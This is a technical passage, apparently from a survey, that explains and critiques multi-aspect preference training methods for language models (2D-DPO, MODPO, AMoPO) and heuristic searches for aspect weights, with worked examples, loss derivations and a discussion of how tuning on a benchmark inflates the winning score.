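| 4 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

With Li and colleagues' weights, response 1 is chosen and response 4 is rejected. Equal weights would select responses 2 and 3 instead. The label for the first pair doesn't record that response 4 is clearer and more complete than response 1.

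Pairing the highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses gives a clearer preference than pairing two at random. If the weighted sums are normally distributed, the highest and lowest of four differ by 2.1 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.1 for a random pair, so random scoring errors are less likely to reverse the label. But the reward model is also most likely to have overrated the highest-scoring response. Li and colleagues also don't describe a minimum gap between the two scores, so four almost equally good responses would still yield a pair whose label would be mostly noise.

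Three rounds raised the win rate of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct on Arena-Hard from 25.1% to 28.3%, then 29.8%, then 30.7%. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 30.7% to 32.6%, and its MT-Bench score rose from 7.31 to 7.46. A single run of 2D-DPO on the existing HelpSteer-2D pairs reached 30.3% on Arena-Hard, 31.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 7.43 on MT-Bench. Arena-Hard has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference between the two approaches could easily be due to chance.

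### Weighting sentences inside the loss

In both approaches, 2D-DPO also uses the scores in the loss. It is easiest to derive from ordinary DPO in stages.

1. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. If $s_t$ is the text so far and $a_t$ the next token, the log-ratio in the DPO loss is

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

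2. Adding up the terms within sentence $k$ gives that sentence's own log-ratio, $U_k$. The loss is still the same as before.
3. Each sentence has a weighted score $r_k = \sum_j w_j r_{k,j}$, where $r_{k,j}$ is its score on aspect $j$. Multiplying each log-ratio by this score changes the loss on a pair to

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_k r^w_k U^w_k - \beta \sum_k r^l_k U^l_k\Big)$$

where $w$ and $l$ as superscripts mark the chosen and rejected responses.

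4. The two responses often differ in length. If $N$ is the number of sentences in the shorter one, training keeps the $N$ highest-scoring sentences of the chosen response and the $N$ lowest-scoring sentences of the rejected one.
5. The best chosen sentence is matched with the worst rejected sentence, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Each match has its own loss, and the total is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(\beta\, r^w_{(k)} U^w_{(k)} - \beta\, r^l_{(k)} U^l_{(k)}\big)$$

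where $(k)$ is the position in this order.

6. Multiplying by the scores would also change the overall strength of $\beta$. To keep it equivalent to 0.2, the value used for ordinary DPO, the program divides $\beta$ by an average score.

The separate losses in step 5 matter even if all the scores are equal. Ordinary DPO has one sigmoid for the whole response, so once the policy clearly favours the chosen response, the updates to all its sentences shrink together. In 2D-DPO, the updates to a matched pair of sentences shrink only when the policy clearly favours the sentence from the chosen response over the other one.

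Li and colleagues justify step 3 by treating each score as a change to $\beta$, and they offer a proof that $\beta$ can vary from token to token. The proof moves $\beta_t$ outside a sum over all possible next tokens, which is valid only if $\beta_t$ is the same for every one of them. But a sentence's score depends on its tokens, so $\beta_t$ can differ between them. Step 5 has a similar gap because it sets $\beta$ to zero for all the other sentences, while the exact solution for the best policy divides the reward by $\beta$ and is therefore undefined at zero. The loss doesn't follow from the standard objective, though it may still work well in practice.

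### Better sentences in rejected responses

The multipliers should ideally penalize good sentences in a rejected response less than bad ones. In HelpSteer-2D, 65.8% of sentences in rejected responses have the top score for correctness, and 42.7% have the top score for helpfulness. Li and colleagues claim that under their loss, "better parts of the rejected response receive less optimization".

The gradient does not support this. If $z$ is the expression inside the sigmoid for one matched pair, an update changes the parameters in the direction

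$$\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\,r^w \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{chosen sentence}) - r^l \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{rejected sentence})\,\big]$$

The score $r^l$ controls how strongly the update lowers the rejected sentence's probability, so the better a rejected sentence is, the more its probability falls. The claim that worse sentences are penalized more would hold only if the program first reversed the scores of rejected sentences. The published code instead divides every score by 4 and adds 1, for chosen and rejected sentences alike, which maps the scale from 0 to 4 onto a scale from 1 to 2.

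The original paper and the version published in April 2025 contain the same claim and code. In both, the claim contradicts an earlier sentence in the same paragraph, which states that higher-scoring sentences get larger gradients in the rejected response too.

The two explanations of the seasons from the first section show what the code does. Response B, the chosen one, has four plain sentences, the second of which gives the wrong angle. Suppose that response A, which is accurate but hard to read, has three sentences, and that the judge's scores lead to these weighted scores:

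| Sentence | Weighted score | Converted score | Multiplier on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 3.7 | 1.93 | 0.98 |
| B2 (wrong angle) | 2.2 | 1.55 | Dropped |
| B3 | 3.9 | 1.98 | 1.00 |
| B4 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.02 |
| A1 | 3.2 | 1.80 | 1.00 |
| A2 | 3.0 | 1.75 | 0.97 |
| A3 | 3.4 | 1.85 | 1.03 |

Among the rejected sentences, A3 is the best and gets the largest push downwards. The differences are small, though, and selection matters much more than the multipliers. Since A has only three sentences, training drops B2 and no longer raises the probability of the wrong angle. If A had four sentences, B2 would stay, with a multiplier of 0.83.

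Selection can also protect good sentences in a rejected response, but only if that response has more sentences than the chosen one. If A had six sentences, selection would drop the two best and keep the other four. If the rejected response isn't longer, all its sentences stay in and the best one gets the largest multiplier. The published histograms of scores suggest that chosen responses have more sentences on average, so selection probably drops sentences from chosen responses more often than it protects sentences in rejected ones.

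Replacing $1 + s/4$ with $2 - s/4$ for rejected sentences, where $s$ is the weighted score, would make the code match the claim. In the example, the multipliers for A1, A2 and A3 would become 1.00, 1.04 and 0.96. *TGDPO* (2025) takes a more general approach, multiplying $\beta$ by a function of each token's reward. Such a function could rise with the reward in chosen responses and fall with it in rejected ones.

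### What the weights can change in 2D-DPO

The code limits the influence of the weights in other ways. The converted scores run from 1 to 2, so a perfect sentence has only twice the multiplier of one that scores 0 on every aspect. A sentence that is entirely false but otherwise perfect has a weighted score of 2.4, which converts to 1.6, or 80% of the maximum.

The paper describes step 6 as using the average score of all the segments in a batch, but the code divides by the average score of the selected sentences, separately for each response. The multipliers therefore depend only on how sentences within the same response compare, not on how much better the chosen response was than the rejected one. If either response has a single sentence, both multipliers equal 1 and the scores affect only which sentences are selected.

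The code also finds sentence boundaries by looking for changes in the scores, so two neighbouring sentences with identical scores on all five aspects would count as one. This would change both the number of matches and which sentences training keeps.

Li and colleagues do give examples where the weights seem to matter a great deal. They trained one model with a weight of 0.2 on clarity and 0.1 on completeness, and another with these weights swapped. Asked about Valentine's Day gifts and about self-worth, the first model gave shorter answers and the second gave more detailed ones. But moving 0.1 of weight between two aspects changes a converted score by at most 0.1, and chosen sentences have an average score of about 1.9, so the multipliers alone are unlikely to explain the difference.

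Selection is a more plausible explanation, because a small change in scores can change which sentences are kept. Completeness never falls from one sentence to the next, while clarity tends to fall, so more weight on completeness favours later sentences in a response. That could teach the model to write longer answers. But two prompts are too few to rule out chance.

### Results for 2D-DPO

The table compares 2D-DPO with ordinary DPO on the same data. The AlpacaEval figures are the length-controlled win rates.

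| Model | Method | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 7.28 |
| | 2D-DPO | 30.3% | 31.5% | 7.43 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | DPO | 25.9% | 31.7% | 7.20 |
| | 2D-DPO | 27.0% | 32.1% | 7.44 |
| Llama-3-8B, no earlier preference training | DPO | 3.7% | 8.1% | 5.21 |
| | 2D-DPO | 6.9% | 10.9% | 5.66 |

2D-DPO is ahead in every comparison, but on Arena-Hard its gains for the first two models are smaller than the margin of error, while its gain for the third is well above it. Li and colleagues suggest that further training improves models less when they have already had extensive preference training.

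The choice of $\beta$ complicates the comparison for Qwen2. Li and colleagues set it to 0.2 for every method, which was also the best of the five values they tried for 2D-DPO. With 0.5, 2D-DPO's win rate on Arena-Hard was 27.4%, below the 29.4% for ordinary DPO. A similar search for DPO might have narrowed the gap.

The gains also don't show how much the aspect scores contributed, because 2D-DPO changes several things at once. Selecting and matching sentences might help even with a single score per sentence. The method treats the sentence scores as correct, although they can be noisy. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) tries to make 2D-DPO more tolerant of this noise, following earlier work on DPO with randomly flipped preference labels.

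### One aspect as the label, the others as a margin

2D-DPO needs a score for every sentence. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, work with whole responses and start from the weighted objective itself. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), needs preference labels for one aspect and reward models for the others. The derivation closely follows that of DPO:

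1. The goal is the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the true aspect rewards, $\sum_j w_j r_j$, minus the usual KL penalty. The weights add up to 1.
2. The exact solution for this policy, rearranged as in DPO, gives

$$\sum_j w_j r_j(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

3. For two responses to the same prompt, subtracting one equation from the other removes $Z(x)$. If $\Delta$ stands for the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's, and $U$ for the log-ratio, then $\sum_j w_j \Delta r_j = \beta\,\Delta U$.
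4. Suppose the labels record which response is better on aspect $k$. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability of a label is $\sigma(\Delta r_k)$. Solving the last equation for $\Delta r_k$ gives

$$\Delta r_k = \frac{\beta\,\Delta U - \sum_{j \neq k} w_j \Delta r_j}{w_k}$$

5. The true rewards for the other aspects are unknown, so MODPO uses estimates $\hat r_j$ from reward models trained in advance. The loss is

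$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\,\Delta U - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j \neq k} w_j\,\Delta \hat r_j\Big)\Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues call the last term the margin. If aspect $k$ has all the weight, the margin disappears and the loss is the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose the labels are for helpfulness, a reward model scores harmlessness, and each aspect has a weight of 0.5. At the start of training $\Delta U$ is zero, so the loss depends only on the margin. The last column gives the factor by which the sigmoid scales the first update, which is 0.5 in ordinary DPO:

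| Harmlessness of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one | Loss at the start | Strength of the first update |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The training signal is strongest when the more helpful response is also the more harmless one. When the two aspects conflict, the signal is weaker but still favours the response labelled more helpful.

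If one response is better by 1 on helpfulness and worse by 3 on harmlessness, its weighted total is lower by 1, so the policy should learn to avoid it. The policy learns this from labels that prefer the less helpful response. With a helpfulness difference of 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that 27% of annotators would give such a label. It has a strength of 0.95, against 0.05 for the opposite label. On average, the push towards the less helpful response is $0.27 \times 0.95 \approx 0.26$, and the push away from it is only $0.73 \times 0.05 \approx 0.03$. Most datasets have one label per pair, so the policy has to learn from disagreements across many similar pairs.

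Dividing by $w_k$ makes the choice of labelled aspect important. If the labels are for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.1, and harmlessness has a weight of 0.9, the margin is nine times the difference in harmlessness. An error of 0.3 in the reward model's estimate of that difference then shifts the expression inside the sigmoid by 2.7, enough to outweigh most helpfulness labels. A developer should therefore probably use labels for an aspect with a substantial weight.

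$\Delta r_k$ is measured in log-odds, so a harmlessness score on a scale from 0 to 4 would need converting to log-odds before the weights had their intended meaning.

A developer with no preference labels can still use the method. Zhou and colleagues suggest labelling pairs at random, which amounts to adding an aspect that doesn't influence the result, so all the useful information comes from the reward models.

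An alternative that needs no reward models is to compute a DPO loss on each aspect's labels and take the weighted sum. Suppose one response is more helpful and the other is safer, and helpfulness has a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The combined loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\,\Delta U) = 0.7$, so the policy shifts towards the more helpful response. This happens whether that response is slightly or extremely unsafe, because each label only records which response won. The margin in MODPO also accounts for the size of the difference.

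Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 items from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tested it on answering questions from a given text, where they combined general preferences with relevance, factuality or completeness. In each case they trained models with a range of weights and compared the resulting fronts. They report that MODPO matched or outperformed existing methods, including reinforcement learning on the weighted sum, which used three times as much computation.

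Much of the compute MODPO saves comes from training the margin reward models once and reusing them for every weight vector. Each new policy then takes about as much compute as one DPO run, but trying 20 weight vectors still takes 20 runs. MODPO also trains on a fixed set of responses, so it doesn't generate and reinforce new responses that the reward models overrate, as reinforcement learning can. Errors in the scores of the existing responses still affect the result.

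### Doing without reward and reference models

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removes the extra models. It builds on SimPO, an earlier variant of DPO that replaces the log-ratio with the average log-probability per token. This average comes from the policy alone, so training needs no reference model. Averaging also prevents a response from scoring lower merely because it has more tokens.

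To bring in the aspects, AMoPO rewrites the prompt once for each of them. The rewritten prompt $x_k$ names the aspect and includes a score for it, so the model learns to associate the aspect with particular responses. The scores come from existing data or a judge, and no reward model has to compute them during training. If $\bar\ell_k(y)$ is the average log-probability per token of response $y$ under the prompt $x_k$, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of aspect $k$, the loss is

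$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMoPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k \alpha_k \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\bar\ell_k(y_w) - \bar\ell_k(y_l)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

Leaving out the other models saves memory, but the policy has to process each pair once per aspect. The loss also lacks the reference policy that DPO uses to keep the trained policy close to its starting point.

The published algorithm uses the same chosen and rejected response for every aspect. In the seasons example, the model would learn to prefer response B even under the prompt about correctness, although B gives the wrong angle. Only the score in the prompt would indicate that B is less accurate. MODPO handles such conflicts in the loss.

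AMoPO chooses its weights during training. For each aspect, it calculates the mean and variance of the probabilities the policy gives to the tokens of the two responses, then draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance. The softmax function then turns the numbers for all aspects into positive weights that add up to 1. Liu and colleagues say this gives priority to aspects on which the model is more confident.

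However, the aspects a model is most confident about are not necessarily the most important. The model may be confident about an aspect because it has already learned it, in which case adding weight to that aspect helps little. COVER instead raises the weight of an aspect that is falling behind.

The random draws may also affect the weights more than the confidence does. If the mean probabilities for three aspects are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, applying the softmax to the means gives weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If the token probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.3, a draw one standard deviation above the mean multiplies an aspect's weight relative to the others by 1.35. In this case, AMoPO would behave much like training with equal weights plus random variation.

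Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on HelpSteer2, using the dataset's own scores plus GPT-4o's scores for how well each response followed instructions. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and report that AMoPO outperformed leading methods by 28.5%. They do not name the measure behind this figure in their abstract. If it is a relative gain in win rate, it could mean a rise from 20% to 25.7%. They also report that the method worked on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

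### Leaving out pairs on which aspects disagree

A developer can choose training pairs with fewer conflicts between aspects instead of building those conflicts into the loss. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* does this with a preference divergence term, which measures how much the preferences for a pair differ across aspects.

In the earlier table of four responses, response 1 scores higher than response 4 on helpfulness and correctness but lower on completeness and clarity. Response 2 scores higher than response 4 on helpfulness and correctness and ties with it on everything else. A method that favours pairs whose aspects agree would therefore prefer the pair of 2 and 4 to the pair of 1 and 4, even though 2 and 4 have a smaller gap between their weighted sums. Any positive weights would also give 2 and 4 the same label, with response 2 ahead.

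Agreement between aspects can also suggest that a label is correct. Suppose one response is better on two aspects, and each aspect's scores identify it 80% of the time, with independent errors. When both aspects' scores favour the same response, that response is the better one about 94% of the time. Halo effects would weaken this evidence, because related errors can make both scores favour the wrong response.

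However, pairs without conflict contain no information about trade-offs. If training used only pairs in which the chosen response was at least as good on every aspect, changing the weights would not change any labels. The policy would learn to avoid responses that are worse on every aspect, but it would not learn from the data how much clarity to give up for a more accurate answer.

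## Finding weights by heuristic search

Most of the methods described so far take the weight vector as given. A developer who doesn't want to set it by judgement can search for it. Such a search needs a set of candidate vectors, a measure of how good each one is, a rule for choosing the next candidate and a rule for stopping. It returns the best vector it has tried, but an untried one may be better.

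A common measure of a set of weights is its accuracy on preference pairs, the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher weighted sum. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every pair in the same order, so accuracy stays the same until a pair switches, then jumps. Gradient-based methods don't work on such a measure, which is one reason to try candidate weights instead.

### The weights in HelpSteer2

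Wang and colleagues searched for a separate weight vector for each of their two HelpSteer2 reward models, one built on Llama 3 70B and the other on Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B:

| Aspect | 70B model | 340B model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Correctness | 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.4 | −0.33 |

The published list of weights for the 340B model contains "0, 3", which is probably a misprint of 0.3. As printed, the list has ten entries, but both models have nine outputs, four of them unused.

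The paper describes the method only as "a search for optimal weights". It gives no range, step size, number of candidates or stopping rule, though it lists the learning rates the researchers tried. All the weights for the 70B model are multiples of 0.05, as a grid search with that step would produce. Most of the 340B model's weights are not, so that search probably used a finer step or a different method. The extra precision matters little, since changing the correctness weight from 0.74 to 0.75 shifts the gap between two responses' totals by at most 0.04 points.

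The two vectors differ most on helpfulness, whose weight is 81% of the correctness weight in one and 41% in the other. Because helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide in HelpSteer2, these different weights could produce very similar rankings.

Wang and colleagues report that their training score, which keeps only the 70B weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, best separated chosen from rejected responses on RewardBench prompts. A new search over three aspects would be unlikely to produce exactly the same three weights, so Wang and colleagues probably reused those from the search over five.

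They used the score to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts for DPO, and as the reward for PPO. Before PPO training, they subtracted the average score of the HelpSteer2 responses and divided by the standard deviation. This cancels the effect of the weights' overall scale, so a search for PPO weights with this normalization needs to consider only their ratios.

### The weights in 2D-DPO

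Li and colleagues write that they followed HelpSteer2 in using a heuristic search to find their weights, which must add up to 1. They chose 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.4 for correctness and 0.1 for each of the other three aspects. In the first version of the paper, the appendix on training settings leaves out one of the 0.1 weights, but a later appendix lists all five.

The paper doesn't report which candidate weights the researchers tried, how they compared them, what data they used or when they stopped. The paper also doesn't make clear whether they trained a model for each candidate.

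They could not have copied the weights from HelpSteer2, which has no separate scores for safety or completeness, but the balance between helpfulness and correctness is similar. Dividing 0.7 between these two aspects in the proportions of the 70B weights gives 0.31 and 0.39, which round to 0.3 and 0.4. A developer could therefore reach the same vector by rounding HelpSteer2's ratio and giving the other aspects equal shares, so we can't tell from the weights whether the search was wide or almost absent.

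Li and colleagues publish benchmark results for only one other vector, which puts all the weight on helpfulness. They show example answers but no scores for the two vectors they used to vary answer style. Readers therefore can't tell from the paper whether 0.3 and 0.4 work better than 0.4 and 0.3, or than equal weights on all five aspects.

### What a search costs

The number of possible vectors grows quickly with the number of aspects and the precision of the weights. If $k$ non-negative weights are all multiples of $1/m$ and add up to 1, the number of vectors is

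$$\binom{m+k-1}{k-1}$$

With five aspects, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 1,001 weight vectors, one with steps of 0.05 has 10,626, and one with steps of 0.01 has about 4.6 million. With ten aspects, even steps of 0.1 give 92,378.

These numbers are small if the search only has to re-weight stored scores. The reward model scores every response once. For each preference pair $n$, the program then stores $\mathbf{d}_n$, the chosen response's aspect scores minus the rejected one's. The accuracy of a weight vector $\mathbf{w}$ on $N$ pairs is

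$$A(\mathbf{w}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_n > 0\big]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the weighted difference is positive and 0 otherwise. RewardBench has 2,985 items in the categories that Wang and colleagues used, so testing one vector of five weights takes about 15,000 multiplications. All 10,626 vectors together need about 160 million, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds. Allowing negative weights enlarges the search but doesn't make it impractical. If each weight can take any value from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.05, there are about 116 million combinations, still within reach of a single graphics processor.

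A search that trains a language model for every candidate takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues report that PPO training of their 70B model took the equivalent of 32 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors. At that rate, training a model for each of 1,001 candidates would take 3.7 years on one such machine, not counting the time to generate and judge test answers.

Their iterative DPO run took 656 hours, most of it spent on inefficient text generation. The responses came from the model as it was before that round of training, so a search could generate and score them once and reuse them for every weight vector. It would have to repeat only the choice of pairs and the training.

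Li and colleagues trained each of their much smaller models for 700 steps on eight A100 GPUs. A full grid search over the weights in increments of 0.1 would have required 700,700 training steps. If their search involved training at all, it probably covered only a small part of that grid.

Checking how well weights rank existing responses takes little compute, but good rankings don't guarantee that a policy trained with those weights will write good responses. A negative weight on verbosity, for example, can improve the rankings without improving what the policy writes. The search can still narrow thousands of weight vectors to a handful, and the developer can then train a model with each.

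As a middle course, the developer can sample several responses per prompt from the current model, select the highest-scoring response under each weight vector, and have people or a judge model compare the selections. This tests the weights on the model's own responses without training, but it does not show how a policy would change if it trained on the weighted sum for thousands of steps.

### Grid, random and coordinate search

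The simplest search methods differ only in how they choose the next candidate and when they stop:

```
GRID SEARCH
  for every vector w on the grid:
      if measure(w) beats the best so far, keep w
  stop at the end of the grid

RANDOM SEARCH
  repeat:
      draw a vector w at random
      if measure(w) beats the best so far, keep w
  stop when the budget runs out

COORDINATE SEARCH
  start from some vector w
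  repeat:
      for each aspect i:
          try every allowed value of w[i], with the other weights fixed
          if one beats the current value, switch to the best of them
  stop when a full pass changes nothing
```

Suppose a developer has five preference pairs with scores for three aspects. The table shows the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's:

| Pair | Correctness | Completeness | Clarity |
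|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |
| 2 | 0 | +3 | −1 |
| 3 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 4 | +3 | −2 | −3 |
| 5 | −2 | +3 | −4 |

Each weight can be 0, 1 or 2. The weights don't have to add up to 1 because only their ratios affect the ranking. A coordinate search that starts from equal weights goes as follows, with the weights in the same order as the columns above:

| Weight under adjustment | Vectors tried | Pairs in the right order | Result |
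|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | – |
| Correctness | (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1) | 3 and 4 | Switch to (2, 1, 1) |
| Completeness | (2, 0, 1) and (2, 2, 1) | 3 and 3 | No change |
| Clarity | (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 2) | 4 and 3 | No change |

A second pass would change nothing, so the search stops after trying seven vectors, with four of the five pairs in the right order. A grid search tries all 26 vectors other than (0, 0, 0) and finds that (1, 1, 0) puts all five pairs in the right order, as does (2, 2, 0), which has the same ratios. To reach (2, 2, 0) from (2, 1, 1), the coordinate search would have to raise completeness and lower clarity at the same time, and neither change helps on its own. If it had adjusted clarity first, it would have moved directly from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0). Running a coordinate search from several starting points, or with the aspects in a different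 order, therefore reduces the risk of missing a better vector.

A random search might begin with (1, 0, 2), (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), which rank two, four and three pairs correctly. It would keep the second. Random draws are wasteful on such a small grid, since it takes 38 to have a 95% chance of finding one of the two winning vectors. They make more sense when there are many aspects and many vectors are nearly as good as the best. If 5% of all vectors would be good enough, 59 independent draws have a 95% chance of including at least one, however many aspects there are.

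Coordinate search also scales well to many aspects. With five aspects and 11 possible values for each weight, one pass tries about 50 vectors, while the full grid has 161,051.

The winning vector in the example gives clarity zero weight because of pairs 4 and 5. Equal weights already put the other three pairs in the right order. If an annotator had mislabelled pair 4 or 5, the search would have fitted the weights to that mistake.

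### Bayesian optimization

When testing each weight vector takes a lot of time or compute, Bayesian optimization can help by using all the earlier results to choose the next one to try. It relies on a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts how well untried vectors will do. *METAMETRICS* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to combine existing automatic metrics into one score that agrees better with human judgement. In its experiment on preference pairs, the scores came from whole reward models rather than from aspects such as correctness, but the weighted sum works the same way.

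1. The program limits each score to its valid range, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and reverses it if lower values are better.
2. The objective is the weight vector whose weighted sum agrees best with the human judgements $z$:

$$\mathbf{w}^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{w}}\; \rho\Big(\sum_i w_i\,\hat y_i,\; z\Big)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the rescaled score from metric $i$, and $\rho$ measures agreement. For translations and summaries, Winata and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is higher when two rankings put more pairs of items in the same order.

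3. The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It starts from the assumption that similar weight vectors give similar results, and a function $k(\mathbf{w}, \mathbf{w}')$ specifies how strongly the results for two vectors should be related. Once the program has tested a few vectors, the surrogate gives a predicted result and an uncertainty for every other vector. The uncertainty is small close to the tested vectors and larger further away.
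4. The program picks a vector that has a high predicted result, a high uncertainty or some of both.
5. It tests that vector, updates the surrogate and returns to step 4, until the results stop improving or the budget runs out.

One common rule for step 4 adds two standard deviations to the prediction. If the surrogate predicts 90% for one vector with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 88% for another with a standard deviation of 3 points, the rule gives them scores of 92 and 94. The program tries the second vector, although its prediction is lower, because it could turn out much better than predicted.

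Winata and colleagues tuned the weights on about 125,000 preference pairs from other collections and then tested the result on RewardBench. To keep the computing costs down, they did not include models with more than 10.7 billion parameters. The last row shows the strongest single reward model within that limit in their results:

| Score | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
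| Searched weights | 93.5% | 98.9% | 86.2% | 90.7% | 98.2% |
| Equal weights | 92.5% | 98.3% | 83.1% | 90.8% | 97.6% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B alone | 92.9% | 95.5% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 97.0% |

The weights found by the search scored one point higher than equal weights, and about three quarters of that gain came from Chat-Hard, the category that pairs a good response with a slightly better one. Equal weights scored lower than the best single model, probably because they gave weaker models as much influence as stronger ones. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored higher than any of these, at 94.1%.

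The search could have evaluated each candidate by re-weighting stored scores, so a random search over thousands of weight vectors might have done about as well. Bayesian optimization is more useful when every candidate requires a training run, but Winata and colleagues did not test that use.

Plain weighted sums worked better than weighting the products of pairs of scores. In question answering, the search often dropped one of two closely related metrics. A metric can therefore get a weight of zero because another already carries the same information, even if people care about the quality it measures.

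### Evolutionary search and language models as searchers

An evolutionary search keeps a group of weight vectors, discards the worst ones and makes new ones from the rest. Mutation changes a weight in one vector. Crossover combines two vectors, for example by taking the weights on helpfulness and correctness from (0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the other three from (0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The weights in the new vector, (0.3, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), add up to 1.2, so the program divides each one by 1.2. Unlike coordinate search, crossover can change several weights at once, but evolutionary search needs a group of measurements in every round.

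Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ERFSL*, used a language model to propose changes to the weights. Their task was a simulated control problem with moving vehicles, and the reward had to balance requirements such as service and energy use. GPT-4o first wrote a separate reward component for each requirement and suggested five weight vectors that would put the components on a similar scale. After training with each vector, a language model summarized the training logs using another prompt. GPT-4o then chose which vectors to start from and which weights to raise, lower or fine-tune, and combined some of the changed vectors by crossover. The search stopped when a trained system met the user's numerical requirements.

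Starting from GPT-4o's initial weights, the search needed 0.4 further rounds on average. When Xie and colleagues made the energy weight 500 times too large, the search needed 5.2 rounds, or about 26 training runs at five weight vectors per round. Without the log summaries it took 6.4 rounds, and with the smaller GPT-4o mini it took 8.6. Each average is over five repetitions. A comparison method that asked the model for complete new reward functions changed the weights in small, random steps and needed many more rounds.

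Halving a weight nine times, or dividing it by ten three times, would be enough to correct one that was 500 times too large. It is harder to tell from the logs which weight is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. In this task, energy use and service were measurable and had clear targets. A language model could not tell from a log of rising helpfulness and falling clarity scores how much of one a reader would give up for the other. Xie and colleagues did not test the method on preference training.

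### Why the winning score is too high

If a developer tests many weight vectors on the same data and keeps the one with the highest accuracy, that accuracy will tend to overstate how well the vector works. Each measured accuracy depends partly on chance, and chance is likely to have raised the highest one more than the others.

The 340B HelpSteer2 model scored 92.0% on RewardBench. If the 2,985 items were independent and all counted equally, the standard error of that figure would be

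$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{2985}} \approx 0.005$$

or about 0.5 percentage points. A different sample of similar items would give a result within about one point of the true accuracy 95% of the time.

This is only an approximation, because RewardBench's overall score averages four category scores. An item in a small category therefore counts more than one in a large category. If the categories had 400, 400, 700 and 1,485 items, an item in one of the smallest would be worth 0.063 points and one in the largest 0.017. With those sizes and the model's actual accuracy in each category, the standard error would be 0.58 points. The reasoning score also gives extra weight to mathematics. Many items come from the same source and probably resemble one another, so the true uncertainty is probably larger still.

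The next table shows how much the winner's score would exceed its true accuracy on average if all the candidates were equally good and each score had a standard error of 0.5 points:

| Candidates tried | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 points | 0.2 points |
| 100 | 1.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,001 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |

The last column is more realistic because neighbouring weight vectors put nearly all pairs in the same order, so the same lucky or unlucky items affect all their scores. This also makes a comparison between two vectors more precise than either score alone. If two vectors disagree on 60 of the 2,985 items, the standard error of the difference is about 0.26 points.

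Tuning the weights on the test probably inflated HelpSteer2's results modestly, because five weights have only four free ratios, far too few to memorize 2,985 pairs. It can't explain the gap of more than 20 points between the 70B models trained on HelpSteer2 and on the original HelpSteer, but it could account for part of the 340B model's 1.2-point lead over the next reward model in the comparison.

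Wang and colleagues argue that the variety of RewardBench's 23 subcategories minimizes the likelihood of overfitting. Variety does make it harder for a few odd items to determine the weights, but it doesn't remove patterns that run through the whole benchmark. If the chosen responses in most subcategories are the shorter ones, a search will give verbosity a negative weight however many items there are.

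RewardBench also has an optional category of older test sets, which Wang and colleagues left out of their overall score. The 70B model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 66.5% there, slightly below the 67.7% of the model trained on the original HelpSteer. The HelpSteer2 model's advantage may depend on the main categories, but this is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect errors in the older sets' labels, because even models trained on matching data can't exceed 70% on many of them.

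### Held-out data

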